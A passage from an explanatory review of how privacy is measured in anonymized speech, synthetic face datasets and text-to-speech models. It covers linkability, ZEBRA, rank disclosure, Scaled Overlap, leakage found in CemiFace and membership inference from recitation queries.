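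| DAIEN-NCFG(−1.0) | 44.28 | 1.0 | 38.3 | 44.71 |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.1 | 37 | 50 |

OHNN-BigVGAN-SC has the same 38% EER as the worked example, but its linkability is 2.5%, far below the 54% that independent utterances would give. In the bell-curve model, an attacker would get 2.5% from about four independent utterances. If the errors of any two utterances have correlation ρ, then n utterances are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of about 0.24, thirty utterances would be equivalent to about four independent ones, and no amount of further speech would raise that number much for this attacker.

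That is good news for the people in the corpus, but 2.5% is still 25 times better than guessing. The EER is also a poor guide to which version is safest. OHNN-HiFiGAN and DAIEN-NCFG(−0.5) have almost the same EER, but the DAIEN version has more than twice the linkability. DAIEN-NCFG(−0.75) has a better EER than OHNN-BigVGAN-SC but worse linkability. One OHNN version has less than half the linkability of the other but the same singling-out rate, so making people harder to name did not make them harder to isolate.

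The version closest to chance, DAIEN-NCFG(−1.0), is nearly useless for training recognizers. It seems to protect privacy by making everyone sound alike. When Zhang and colleagues plotted each speaker's average voice, 1,504 of the 1,511 fell in the same region, which contains mostly men's voices in the original recordings.

All these figures may overstate privacy. The attacker used a recognizer trained on ordinary speech to compare the synthetic voices with undisguised recordings. The VoicePrivacy organizers would call this an ignorant attacker, the weakest kind. In experiments by Arefeen and colleagues, retraining on disguised speech made the attack on B5 much stronger, and it could do the same here. The data for retraining is easy to get, since each synthetic utterance corresponds to one in the original corpus, which is available to researchers. If the OHNN network shifts a person's utterances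 in a consistent way, a retrained recognizer might learn to undo the shift, and then the correlation that protected people in this test would no longer help them.

In *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026), Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues retrained their attacker and tested it on disguised telephone conversations between strangers. The test covered 1,753 speakers, with 5, 10 or 15 utterances on each side of every comparison. When the attacker averaged the embeddings, the equal error rate (EER) fell from 18.7% with five utterances to 13.7% with fifteen. It would have fallen to about 6% if the utterances had been independent, so the errors were correlated. But part of that correlation came from the attacker's method. When they instead pooled the detailed features of all the utterances, before the recognizer condensed them into one embedding, the EER with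 fifteen utterances was 7.0%. Averaging had therefore understated how much the disguised speech revealed about who was speaking.

More speech also provides more words that can help identify the speaker. With fifteen disguised utterances, a recognizer trained only on ordinary speech had an EER of 37.6%. A program that judged the speaker by style and vocabulary, using only automatic transcripts of the same utterances, had an EER of 28.2%, and combining the two lowered it to 22.6%. An earlier paper, *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues, 2025), proposed transcribing the speech, having a program paraphrase it, and synthesizing the paraphrase, and reported that this was effective against attacks based on wording. This defense suits a call center that wants to know what its customers complain about, but not one that needs their exact words.

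### Are some voices naturally easy to link?

Linkability counts successes over a whole group, so it is an average too. It is the same for a system that exposes everyone one time in ten and a system that exposes one person in ten every time. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, therefore computed a separate linkability for each of the 4,949 test speakers that Vauquier and colleagues had used. They attacked two VoicePrivacy baselines, B3 and B5, with three different recognizers, all retrained on the output of the system under attack, and gave the recognizers one, three or five utterances per person. In each of the 18 resulting configurations, they tested every speaker 55 times, with between 21 and 22,024 candidates.

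Within a configuration, many speakers were never linked, and another large group was linked almost every time. With one utterance, most speakers had a linkability near 0, and with five, most were linked in all 55 tests. A tester looking at any one of these configurations could easily conclude that some people are recognizable and others are not.

Speakers who were safe from one recognizer with one anonymization system were often among the most exposed when the recognizer, the system or the amount of speech changed. Dufour and colleagues compared 4,949 speakers across 18 configurations and called a speaker "easy to link" in a configuration if their score was in the top quarter. Only 5 speakers were easy to link in all 18, but 4,300 (86.9%) were easy to link in at least one. Only 166 speakers were in the bottom quarter in all 18, while 92.4% were there at least once.

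Some people are probably somewhat easier to link in general, but this tendency seems too weak to predict who will be exposed in a particular attack. If each configuration had picked its top quarter at random, about 99.4% of speakers would have been easy to link at least once, compared with the 86.9% observed. Dufour and colleagues also compared pairs of lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of people on both lists divided by the number on either. For the easy-to-link lists, it was about 0.39 when only the recognizer changed and about 0.29 when only the anonymization system or the amount of speech changed. Two random quarters would give 0.14. This benchmark is rough, because many speakers tie at 0 or 1 and some lists may be longer than a quarter, which would raise the overlap expected by chance.

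A developer can't run one test, remove the contributors who were easy to link and declare the rest safe, because another attacker would find a different set. For the same reason, a recognizer's failure to find the podcaster last year doesn't show that she is safe now. A quarter of the speakers will always be the easiest to link, even under a system that protects everyone well, so the absolute scores matter too. In this study, those scores were alarming with five utterances.

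### The strongest evidence in a test

In *The Privacy ZEBRA*, Nautsch, Patino and colleagues (2020) looked for numbers that describe the worst cases directly. They borrowed their approach from forensic science, where an expert reports how strong the evidence is and leaves the verdict to the court. They object that the EER assumes the worst possible threshold for the attacker, which no sensible attacker would choose. They convert each score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the two recordings come from the same person than if they come from different people. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

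ZEBRA reports an expected disclosure and a worst-case disclosure. The expected disclosure is the average information, in bits, that an attacker gains from the scores across every possible prior belief. It ranges from 0 for perfect privacy to about 0.72 for no privacy. The worst-case disclosure is the strongest likelihood ratio in the whole test, in either direction, because strong evidence that somebody is *not* the speaker also reveals information. ZEBRA grades this ratio from A for below 10 to F for a million or more.

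Nautsch and colleagues applied this to two baseline disguise methods from the 2020 contest, using recordings of women. The expected disclosure was 0.58 bits for undisguised speech, 0.36 for B2 and 0.11 for B1, so B1 looked much better on average. But all three got the same worst-case grade, C, which covers ratios from 100 to 10,000. Even B1 therefore left fairly strong evidence in at least one comparison.

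The letters are coarse, though, and can group very different risks together. The strongest ratio was about 190 for B1 and about 3,800 for B2. If this evidence points toward a match and the attacker began with 1,000 equally likely suspects, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the ratio gives a probability of about 16% that the match is right for B1 and about 79% for B2. The worst case also depends on the single most extreme score in the test, so it can change a lot from one sample of speakers to another.

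A steadier measure at the same end of the scale is the share of true matches found at a fixed, very low false match rate. Carlini and colleagues judge membership inference this way, and Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) applied the method to disguised voices in *VoxGuard*. They attacked B5 with a retrained recognizer and 30 enrollment recordings per person, and compared two ways of using the recordings. Comparing the disguised utterance with the average of the 30 gave an EER of 36.3%. Comparing it with each recording separately and keeping the best score gave 35.1%, which is practically the same. At a false match rate of 0.01%, however, the averaging attacker found 0.18% of the true matches and the best-score attacker found 18.8%, about a hundred times as many.

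The threshold for a 0.01% false match rate rests on only five false matches, because Tsaprazlis and colleagues used 100,000 pairs, half of them from different people. But the gap is also large at 0.1%, which allows fifty false matches (1.15% against 19.3%). They explain the gap by saying that averaging dilutes a strong match with weak ones. If so, the linkability figures of Vauquier and colleagues and of VoxTubeS, which come from averaged embeddings, may also leave out people whom an attacker using the best score would find.

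### How far a rank narrows the search

An attack can fail to name the right person and still be useful. If a detective has 10,000 suspects and a recognizer puts the speaker in third place, the detective has not identified anyone but can now check a handful of people by other means. Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, proposed a way to measure this. The tester ranks all N candidates by similarity to each test recording, notes the rank of the true speaker, and estimates the probability pₖ that the true speaker comes out at rank k. The disclosure at rank k is

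log₂(N × pₖ) bits

If the ranking is useless, every rank has probability 1/N and the disclosure is 0. Identifying one person among N takes log₂ N bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Disclosures from independent sources add up, so a tester can estimate what an attacker gains by combining sources such as pitch and wording.

On ordinary telephone speech by 11,696 people, where full identification takes 13.5 bits, pitch revealed 1.0 bit on average and style of wording 0.7. The distribution of speech sounds revealed 2.45 bits and put the right person first in 10.8% of cases, yet it looked less revealing than pitch when measured by the equal error rate (EER). When Bäckström and colleagues fitted a separate model to each speaker, they found that some people were perfectly identifiable from any one of these features, even though the average speaker was not. More reassuringly, the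 disclosure from pitch grew with the length of the recordings at first, then leveled off and even fell slightly, probably because people's pitch changes over time.

Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, applied the measure to the seven systems from the Attacker Challenge, with 40 speakers. Two of them, T8-5 and T10-2, had almost identical equal error rates (EERs) in the 2024 contest, 40.9% and 40.8%. The true speaker ranked first 4.6% of the time for T8-5, not far above the 2.5% expected by chance, but 69.4% of the time for T10-2. These rates correspond to 0.88 bits of disclosure for T8-5 and 4.79 for T10-2, out of the 5.3 needed to identify one of 40 people.

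The EER only partly explains this contrast. Chandra and colleagues suspect that T10-2 re-synthesized the enrollment recordings in the speakers' own voices instead of disguising them. If so, the contest's attacker compared disguised speech with practically undisguised speech, and the mismatch raised the EER. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by pooling the enrollment and trial recordings. Arefeen and colleagues also exposed the system by using a better attacker, without any new metric. Chandra and colleagues warn that any metric, including theirs, will overstate privacy if the attacker is weak.

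### Recognizable without a voice match

The measures so far all depend on comparing voices. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) instead considered an attacker who works out a few facts about the speaker and looks for people who fit. They took 72 celebrities from a public speech collection and described each by gender, one of three age groups, one of 29 accents and one of six professions. Based on their true attributes, 38.9% of the celebrities had a combination that nobody else in the group shared. Programs that guessed the attributes from each person's recordings were right about gender 99% of the time but about profession only 60% of the time. Based on these guesses, 31.9% still had a unique combination.

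The program's errors made some celebrities easier to isolate. Wrong guesses broke up some of the larger groups of people with the same profile, so the share of people in a group of fewer than five rose slightly, from 65.3% to 68.1%.

Rahman and colleagues then disguised single utterances with four VoicePrivacy baselines and matched the guessed profiles to profiles from the speakers' ordinary recordings. They report that the attack named the right person in 18 to 29% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 33% for undisguised speech and 1.4% for guessing. When they matched against the true attributes instead, they report 42% success for B5, but their programs guessed the age group correctly for only 36% of speakers disguised with B5. A match requires all four attributes to be right, so 42% is not possible if the rate covers everyone. Perhaps it leaves out speakers whose profile matched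 nobody, in which case the other rates may also be too high.

The uniqueness figures don't have this problem, but they depend on the size of the group. With these categories, the four attributes have 1,044 possible combinations, so many people will be unique in a group of 72 but hardly anyone will be in a country of millions. An attacker who already knows that the speaker belongs to a small group, such as the patients of one clinic, has a much better chance of identifying them.

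Vauquier and colleagues had left such attacks out of their framework because the attacker would need a table of attributes for every candidate, which they considered highly unrealistic. That judgment seems right for 22,024 anonymous volunteers but much less so for celebrities, whose age, nationality and profession are on Wikipedia. The company with the voice catalogue is somewhere in between. If only one of its 1,000 contributors is a woman over seventy with a Welsh accent, a catalogue voice with those traits would point to her even if no recognizer found a match.

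## When a generated face resembles a real person, is that leakage or coincidence?

A newly generated face, like a newly generated voice, has no source person for a tester to look up, so face researchers have instead tried searching the generator's training photographs for the closest match. This matters for face recognition, which developers long trained on photographs scraped from the web without consent. The creators of well-known collections such as VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M have since withdrawn them. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) found 25 synthetic datasets meant to replace such collections, most with several images of each invented person. These datasets don't protect anyone if the invented people are really the people in the training photographs.

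### Searching for the nearest real face

In the usual test, a recognizer turns every synthetic face and every training photograph into an embedding. The tester then sets a similarity threshold that only a small share, such as 0.1%, of pairs of real photographs of different people exceed. The result is the share of synthetic faces whose nearest neighbor, the most similar training photograph, scores above the threshold. Researchers have read a high share as a sign of identity leakage, meaning that the outputs resemble people in the training data more closely than chance resemblance between strangers explains.

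Other researchers have looked for training identities in different ways, some with safeguards that this test lacks. In *This Person (Probably) Exists*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained GANs on photographs of people they had selected, then played an attacker who had other photographs of 8,631 people, including everyone in the training set. The attacker trained a classifier to name these people, generated about 17,000 faces, and counted how often the classifier gave each name. Anyone named more than 20 times, ten times the average, was a suspected member of the training set.

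Webster and colleagues could measure how often their attack wrongly flagged someone as being in a GAN's training set, because most of the 8,631 people they considered were not in it. When the GAN had trained on 220 people, the attack flagged 49 people, and 37 of them were in the training set. When it had trained on 880, the attack flagged 21 and only 3 were correct, hardly better than guessing. But a large training set did not protect everyone. In another experiment, the training set had 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The attack flagged 32 people, and 18 of them were among the 80.

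Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021), in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, examined StyleGAN2, a GAN that its developers had trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. They used five face recognizers to compare the similarity of random pairs of real portraits with that of random pairs of one real and one generated face. The comparison included no real people from outside the training data. Two recognizers scored the mixed pairs as more alike, two scored the real pairs as more alike, and the fifth showed no difference. The recognizers' accuracy doesn't explain the split, because the two whose scores suggested leakage ranked second and fourth in accuracy on a separate set of photographs.

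With one of those two, ArcFace, mixed pairs crossed the 0.1% threshold 6.6 times as often as real pairs. Tinsley and colleagues concluded that people in the training data are 6.6 times more likely to be falsely matched than people outside it. This doesn't follow, because the real portraits in both kinds of pair came from the training data. They had also set the generator to favor faces near the average, and an average face may resemble everybody a little more, including people outside the training data.

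Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, also tested StyleGAN2 but used real strangers from a separate collection as a reference. Their 11,000 generated faces had more lookalikes in FFHQ than the reference predicted. The closest pairs were mostly children, whom recognizers confuse because they are rarely trained on children's faces. When Colbois and colleagues required the generated faces to differ from one another by a minimum amount, most of the children were removed and the excess almost disappeared. The closest remaining pairs seemed to be mostly East Asian faces, perhaps another group this recognizer distinguishes poorly.

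A generator can also copy a particular photograph, which is easier to prove than a likeness. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of its 350,000 most-duplicated training images, and suspected memorization when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. Among these 175 million images, they found near-copies of 94 training images by a strict distance measure and of 109 after checking by eye. A recognizable person was the main subject in 58% of them.

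In a smaller experiment by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed distance threshold failed because almost every image it flagged showed blue sky or green landscape. Two pictures of blue sky are close to each other even if neither was copied from the other. It worked better to check whether a generated image was unusually close to one training image compared with its other near neighbors.

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared every image in six synthetic face datasets with every image used to train the dataset's generator, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset. All six contained images that several observers unanimously judged to show a person from the training data. DCFace had such matches among its 100 most similar pairs, even though its developers had already removed images that were too similar to the training data.

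Nearly all the pairs also exceeded the threshold for a false match rate of 0.01%, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel warned against treating that proportion as a leakage rate. Some high-scoring pairs showed young children, some synthetic images contained no face, and some pairs did not look like the same person to a human observer.

### How many matches chance produces

When the podcaster's lawyer compared one advertisement with 1,000 contributors at an FMR of 0.1%, one false match was to be expected. A synthetic face usually goes up against a far larger crowd. CASIA-WebFace, a collection that many developers have used to train face generators, has about 494,000 photographs. If the comparisons are independent, the expected number of false matches for one synthetic face is

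494,000 × 0.001 = 494

and the probability of having none is about e^−494, which is zero for all practical purposes. The test would therefore report 100% leakage for a generator that had never seen any of these photographs.

The comparisons are not independent, because the photographs show only about 10,600 people and a face that resembles one photograph of a person probably resembles the others too. But even if all the photographs of one person count as a single comparison, each synthetic face would have about 10.6 false matches on average, and only one face in 40,000 would have none.

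A stricter threshold helps only if it is much stricter. Limiting chance matches to 1% of synthetic faces would require an FMR of about one in 49 million under the independence assumption, and finding the right threshold would take hundreds of millions of pairs of faces from different people. Testers often use far fewer. The standard protocol of LFW, a popular face benchmark, has 3,000 such pairs, so a threshold set for an FMR of 0.1% depends on about three of them.

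Keeping only the most similar pairs doesn't rule out coincidence either. Comparing DCFace's 550,000 images with CASIA-WebFace takes about 272 billion comparisons. A recognizer that wrongly accepted only one pair in 100 million would still accept about 2,700 pairs of strangers, more than the 1,500 pairs that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel inspected. Their visual check was therefore essential. Their best examples are persuasive because the images look like altered copies, which a high similarity score alone would not show.

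### Leakage from photographs the generator never saw

In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked whether the usual test fails in this way. They ran it on nine synthetic datasets with five recognizers of different designs, comparing each dataset with four real collections: CASIA-WebFace, FFHQ, CelebA (photographs of about 10,000 celebrities) and WebFace4M (4.2 million photographs). Some of the generators had used a given collection and others had not, so a sound test should have distinguished between the two groups.

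At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, at least 99.9% of the images in each of the nine synthetic datasets matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, and the same was true of WebFace4M. Yet five of the datasets had no connection with CASIA-WebFace through the generator's training or conditioning, and five had none with WebFace4M. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call matches without such a connection *phantom leakage*.

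Web collections overlap, so a generator might have learned the same celebrities from another source. The group's 2025 survey offered this explanation for GANDiffFace, a dataset whose images resembled people in CASIA-WebFace although its generator had trained only on FFHQ. Overlap may explain some of the phantom leakage, but it is a poor explanation for SynFace and SynMulti-PIE, whose identities come from generators trained on FFHQ, because every one of their images had a match. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also paired each person in CASIA-WebFace with the most similar stranger. These pairs of real people exceeded the threshold too, and they were more alike than the closest pairs of a real and a synthetic face.

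The choice of recognizer could also change the result greatly. For HyperFace, whose generator was trained partly on CelebA, the share of images with a match in CelebA was 0.3% with IResNet18, 57.4% with TransFace and 97.4% with EdgeFace. The thresholds for all three recognizers were set to give the same false match rate (FMR) on the same LFW pairs.

At its nominal false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, IResNet18 should produce chance matches almost 100% of the time here as well, so it must have accepted strangers far less often than that. If each of the 10,000 or so celebrities counts as one comparison, a result of 0.3% implies an FMR of about one in 3 million. A recognizer's FMR applies to a particular kind of photograph and can change by a factor of thousands when the photographs change. A developer could thus report 0.3% leakage and a critic 97.4%, both with correct calculations.

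### Scaled Overlap

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose to ask instead whether synthetic faces are closer to real people than real people are to each other. For each synthetic face in a dataset S, the tester finds the most similar photograph in the real dataset R. For each photograph in R, the tester finds the most similar photograph of a *different* person in R. All similarities are averages over the five recognizers, so that the errors of any one matter less. The result is the Scaled Overlap (SO):

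SO(S, R) = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx, with x from −1 to 1

Here f_S(x) is the probability density of the similarity x between a synthetic face and its nearest real neighbor, and F_R(x) is the share of real photographs whose nearest stranger has a similarity of x or less. The integral is the probability that a random synthetic face is closer to its nearest real neighbor than a random real face is to its nearest stranger. This is the AUC calculation applied to nearest neighbors and multiplied by 100.

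Suppose four real faces have nearest strangers at distances of 0.30, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.47, and four synthetic faces have nearest real neighbors at 0.33, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.62. The synthetic values exceed one, two, three and four of the real values, respectively. The synthetic value is therefore larger in 10 of the 16 pairs, so the SO is 62.5.

An SO of 50 means that synthetic faces are as close to real people as real strangers are to one another. A higher value points to leakage across the dataset. A much lower one means that synthetic faces are farther from real people than strangers are from one another, perhaps because the generator has learned the population badly. SO doesn't count exposed people, so a value of 50 doesn't mean a leakage rate of 50%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues want synthetic datasets to come close to 50 without exceeding it, and suggest a limit slightly below 50 because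 some photographs in real collections are labeled with the wrong name.

They also compute an identity-level SO by averaging the embeddings of all images of each person, real or synthetic, and comparing the averages. The table gives some of their 36 comparisons. The "Usual test" column shows the share of synthetic images above the 0.1% threshold, with the five recognizers combined.

| Synthetic dataset | Real dataset | Role of the real dataset | Usual test | SO, images | SO, identities |
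|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Conditioning | 100% | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Training and conditioning | 100% | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Training and conditioning | 100% | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiffFace | WebFace4M | None | 100% | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | Training | 100% | 19.3 | 44.4 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | Training and conditioning | 100% | 20.4 | 43.4 |
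| SynFace | CASIA-WebFace | None | 100% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| HyperFace | WebFace4M | Training | 100% | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | Training | 8.8% | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Only three comparisons have an identity-level SO above 50, and in all three the generator had used the real dataset. The SO therefore produced no phantom leakage above 50, a clear improvement on the usual test. Below 50, it is less good at distinguishing datasets the generator used from those it didn't. IDiffFace scores higher against a collection it never used than DCFace does against one it trained on, so an SO in the forties is weak evidence of whether the generator used the real dataset.

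In a further check, Borsukiewicz and colleagues mixed real photographs into HyperFace and found that the SO rose in a straight line with their share p:

SO(p) = (1 − p) × SO_synth + p × SO_leak

where SO_synth is the score of the synthetic images alone and SO_leak that of the added photographs. With FFHQ the line behaved differently. Each portrait there counts as a separate person, and they had removed the added portraits from the reference set, so no other picture of the same person remained to match. The added portraits then behaved like strangers, which confirmed 50 as the value for real data without leakage.

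### The real people inside CemiFace

CemiFace has by far the highest score because of its design. Sun, Patras and colleagues (2024) wanted to generate synthetic faces that were good for training face recognizers. In *CemiFace*, they grouped real photographs by how close each was to the center of its person's embeddings, and trained a recognizer on each group. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 89.5% for the recognizer trained on the most typical photographs, 82.4% for the least typical, and 91.8% for a group in between. They therefore built a diffusion model that generates faces at a chosen, moderate similarity to a given face.

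The generator is conditioned on a given face, called the inquiry image. A recognizer computes the image's embedding, and the generator receives it together with the desired similarity m. During training, a penalty pushes the similarity between the generated face and the inquiry image toward m. All faces generated from one inquiry image then count as one new person, with the inquiry image as the center. If the inquiry image shows a real person, that person is the center of the "new" identity by construction.

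This explains how images can look harmless one at a time while the identity leaks. Suppose each generated face has a cosine similarity of m to the real person and deviates from that person in its own random direction. Averaging n faces cancels most of the deviations, and the average has a similarity to the real person of

m / √(m² + (1 − m²)/n)

With m = 0.5, a single image has a similarity of 0.5, and averaging the embeddings of 50 images raises it to 0.97. The true gain is probably smaller because real deviations are not fully independent. But the model's predicted similarity of m² = 0.25 between two images of the same synthetic person is close to the average of 0.296 that the 2025 survey measured in CemiFace. An attacker who averages embeddings, as in the speech tests, would get the same benefit.

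Borsukiewicz and colleagues also found real photographs in the dataset. CemiFace has 55 images per identity, and files 51 to 55 were copies of a real image used in conditioning. The developers of DCFace had earlier repeated one image five times per identity on purpose, to make the training labels more consistent, but that image was generated. The 2025 survey had noticed the identical files in CemiFace and described them as deliberate label noise. It had compared the dataset only with CASIA-WebFace, the generator's training data, so it could not find the source of the copies. If all 10,000 identities have such copies, the dataset contains 50,000 copies of real photographs, although researchers use it to avoid real faces.

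Without the copies, the scores fell only a little. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report the new values as 0.89 for identities and 0.49 for images, evidently on a scale from 0 to 1, so they correspond to 89 and 49. Their mixing formula supports this reading. Copies make up 5 of every 55 images, or one in eleven. If they score 100, the whole dataset should score 10/11 × 49 + 1/11 × 100 = 53.6, almost exactly the 53.7 in the table. The copies therefore explain why the image-level score is above 50, but the generated images also show identity-level leakage.

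CemiFace has an identity-level SO of 44.4 against CASIA-WebFace, which its generator was trained on, and 93.3 against WebFace4M, which supplied its conditioning. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that conditioning can cause more leakage than training, and that earlier studies missed this because they searched only the training data. The evidence is strong for CemiFace but weaker as a general rule, because no other dataset in the study separates training from conditioning so clearly. SFace2 and IDNet used CASIA-WebFace for both purposes, and the study did not test IDiffFace against the 5.8 million photographs used to train the recognizer that conditions it.

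In all three leaking datasets, each synthetic identity corresponds to one real person, and this shared design may matter more than the distinction between training and conditioning. The link is a photograph in CemiFace and a label in SFace2 and IDNet, where the generator learned to draw "person 57" from photographs of the real person 57 and the dataset's makers then used it to generate person 57. HyperFace instead starts from points that an optimization procedure has spread far apart in embedding space, and it scores only 14.2 against WebFace4M. A voice model that learns a separate list of numbers for each speaker has a similar one-to-one link unless its developers draw new lists, although testing voice models requires different methods.

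### What the reference leaves out

Scaled Overlap (SO) uses the resemblance between real strangers as its reference, and that reference can be too high or too low. If a collection lists the same person under two names, the tester mistakes two photographs of that person for photographs of strangers. This raises the reference and lowers the SO, which hides leakage. This error may partly explain why all nine datasets score between 0 and 2.3 against CelebA at the identity level, including the two whose generators were trained on CelebA.

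The recognizers could cause the opposite error. One of the five was trained on CASIA-WebFace, and two on Glint360K, a larger collection that includes photographs from CASIA-WebFace. Training pushes different people's embeddings apart, so a recognizer may rate strangers from its own training data as less alike than other strangers, which would lower the reference and raise the SO. Averaging the five recognizers doesn't correct a weakness they share. Children's faces are probably one such weakness. The 2025 survey found another with face masks, where a single photograph of someone wearing one was among the closest matches for several synthetic datasets.

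None of the five recognizers had trained on output from the generators under test. In the speech benchmarks, an attacker who retrained on a system's output found traces that an ordinary recognizer had missed. The same could happen with faces, so an SO below 50 shows only that these recognizers found no excess.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues adapted an older statistical test that uses real examples the generator has never seen. Developers usually train face generators on a whole collection, so the adapted test replaces those examples with comparisons within the real dataset. Its reference therefore consists of the people in the training data. Comparing against people from the same source who were left out of training would distinguish a generator that has learned what such a population looks like from one that has memorized the people it was trained on. Testers of synthetic records set aside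 a control group for this reason. For faces, a developer would have to set one aside before training.

The tester also needs the training data to compute the score. An outsider may be unable to do this for generators built on models such as Stable Diffusion, whose training sets are enormous and often undisclosed.

### Does a score below 50 protect the few?

A dataset with a low SO can still closely reproduce some people in the training data. HyperFace has an image-level SO of 14.7 against WebFace4M. If each added photograph of a real person scores 100, the mixing formula implies that someone could replace about 41% of HyperFace's images with such photographs before the score reached 50. If only 1% of its identities were exact likenesses of real people, its identity-level SO would rise from 14.2 to at most 15.1, an increase too small to notice.

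The SO also depends only on the order of the similarities. In the small example above, raising the highest synthetic value from 0.62 to 0.99, which would indicate a near copy, leaves the score at 62.5. A person whose face the generator reproduces exactly therefore counts no more than one with a fairly close lookalike.

DCFace scores 43.4 against CASIA-WebFace, safely below 50, yet Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found images in it that differ only slightly from CASIA-WebFace photographs. IDiffFace scores 38.8 against FFHQ, and they found likenesses of FFHQ people in it too. A dataset can score below 50 and still contain a few close likenesses if most of its images keep a normal distance from real people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their metric describes whole datasets, and recommend direct comparison with manual checking to find the worst individual cases.

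In an analysis closer to the level of individuals, they listed the ten real photographs most similar to each synthetic image and counted how many people these showed. There were usually six to eight, which suggests that a typical synthetic face blends several people or merely has several lookalikes. But a single person dominated the list for 6.6% of the images in SFace2 (about 69,000) and 5.6% of those in IDNet.

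In *SynthProv*, Singh et al. (2024) tried to identify the people in two training sets, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, whose faces leaked most, by analyzing the internal space from which a generator draws its faces. They called these people "leaking reals". Unlike the SO, which gives one number for everybody, this method identifies individuals, but it requires access to the generator.

Earlier attacks suggest that leakage is more likely for people with many photographs, or many copies of one photograph, in the training data. In the experiments by Webster and colleagues, the people exposed were the 80 with fifteen times as many photographs as the rest. In those by Nasr and colleagues, most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, although the search had deliberately favored duplicates. Unusual images can be at risk even without repetition. When Nasr and colleagues picked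 the 500 images least like the others in the training set of Imagen, Google's diffusion model, they recovered three that had each appeared only once. The same search of 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion's training data recovered none.

To test one person's claim, a tester could compare the synthetic faces with that person and with, say, 999 similar people who were not in the training data. If the person has the closest synthetic match of all 1,000, the probability of this happening by luck is one in 1,000, provided the other 999 are comparable in age, ethnicity and type of photograph. A tester who repeated the comparison for 10,000 contributors would expect about ten such results by luck.

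## Can a voice model's output show whose recordings trained it?

Current text-to-speech models can imitate almost anyone from a short clip, so a convincing copy of the podcaster's voice is weak evidence that the company trained on her recordings. But a model may imitate people in its training data slightly more closely than people outside it, and an auditor can try to measure that difference.

### Asking the model to recite

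Cai and colleagues built a membership inference attack of this kind that needs only the model's audio output. The auditor can send the model text and reference clips and analyze what comes back, but can't see its parameters. To test whether a model trained on a particular speaker, the auditor goes through these steps:

1. Collect a few clips of the person, three by default, with their transcripts. The auditor needn't know whether these clips were in the training data.
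2. Send the model each clip as the reference voice, together with the clip's own transcript as the text to speak. A perfect response would reproduce the clip. Cai and colleagues call this query *recitation*, and they repeat it with five random seeds because the output varies from run to run.
3. Join the generated clips into one long recording, and do the same with the originals.
4. Compute a speaker embedding for each of the two long recordings with a recognizer.
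5. Take the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. If it exceeds a threshold, conclude that the person was in the training data.

In recitation, the model copies the general sound of a stranger's voice but tends to say the sentence in a smoother, more generic way. For a person in the training data, it may also reproduce finer habits of accent and timbre. In a check on single recordings, using the whole clip as reference instead of half of it raised the similarity for both members and non-members, and roughly doubled the gap between them, from 0.010 to 0.019.

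The exact words hardly matter for identifying a speaker. When Cai and colleagues replaced half the content words with similar-sounding ones, the AUC fell only from 0.980 to 0.971. Joining the audio clips matters more, because recognizers do poorly on short ones. For the hardest model to attack, the AUC was 0.841 with joined audio and 0.772 with averaged embeddings. Garg and colleagues also found that averaging did worse than joining on disguised telephone speech.

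### How well the attack worked

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned three public models, F5-TTS, XTTS-v2 and CosyVoice2, which means they continued training them on a smaller, more specific set of recordings. The recordings came from VCTK, in which 110 English speakers read about 400 sentences each, and from a collection of British dialect recordings by 120 people. The researchers picked 50 speakers from each collection, fine-tuned the models on recordings by some of them (5,000 utterances for VCTK and 3,000 for the dialects), and left the others out as non-members.

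The attack's AUC ranged from 0.841, for XTTS-v2 on VCTK, to nearly 1, for CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS on the dialect recordings. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, the AUC was 0.980, and the attack found 85.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. In a separate experiment, the attack found about 47% of members with one clip, 82% with three and 95% with seven to nine.

These are strong results, but members scored higher than non-members by an average of only 0.041 among men and 0.034 among women. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 requires a gap of about 2.9 standard deviations, so the standard deviation must have been only about 0.013. Anything that moves the podcaster's score by a few hundredths could therefore hide her membership or falsely suggest it. The experiment's clips for members and non-members came from the same collection as the training data, whereas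 podcast clips would differ in microphone, room and audio compression. Some voices are also probably easier to imitate than others.

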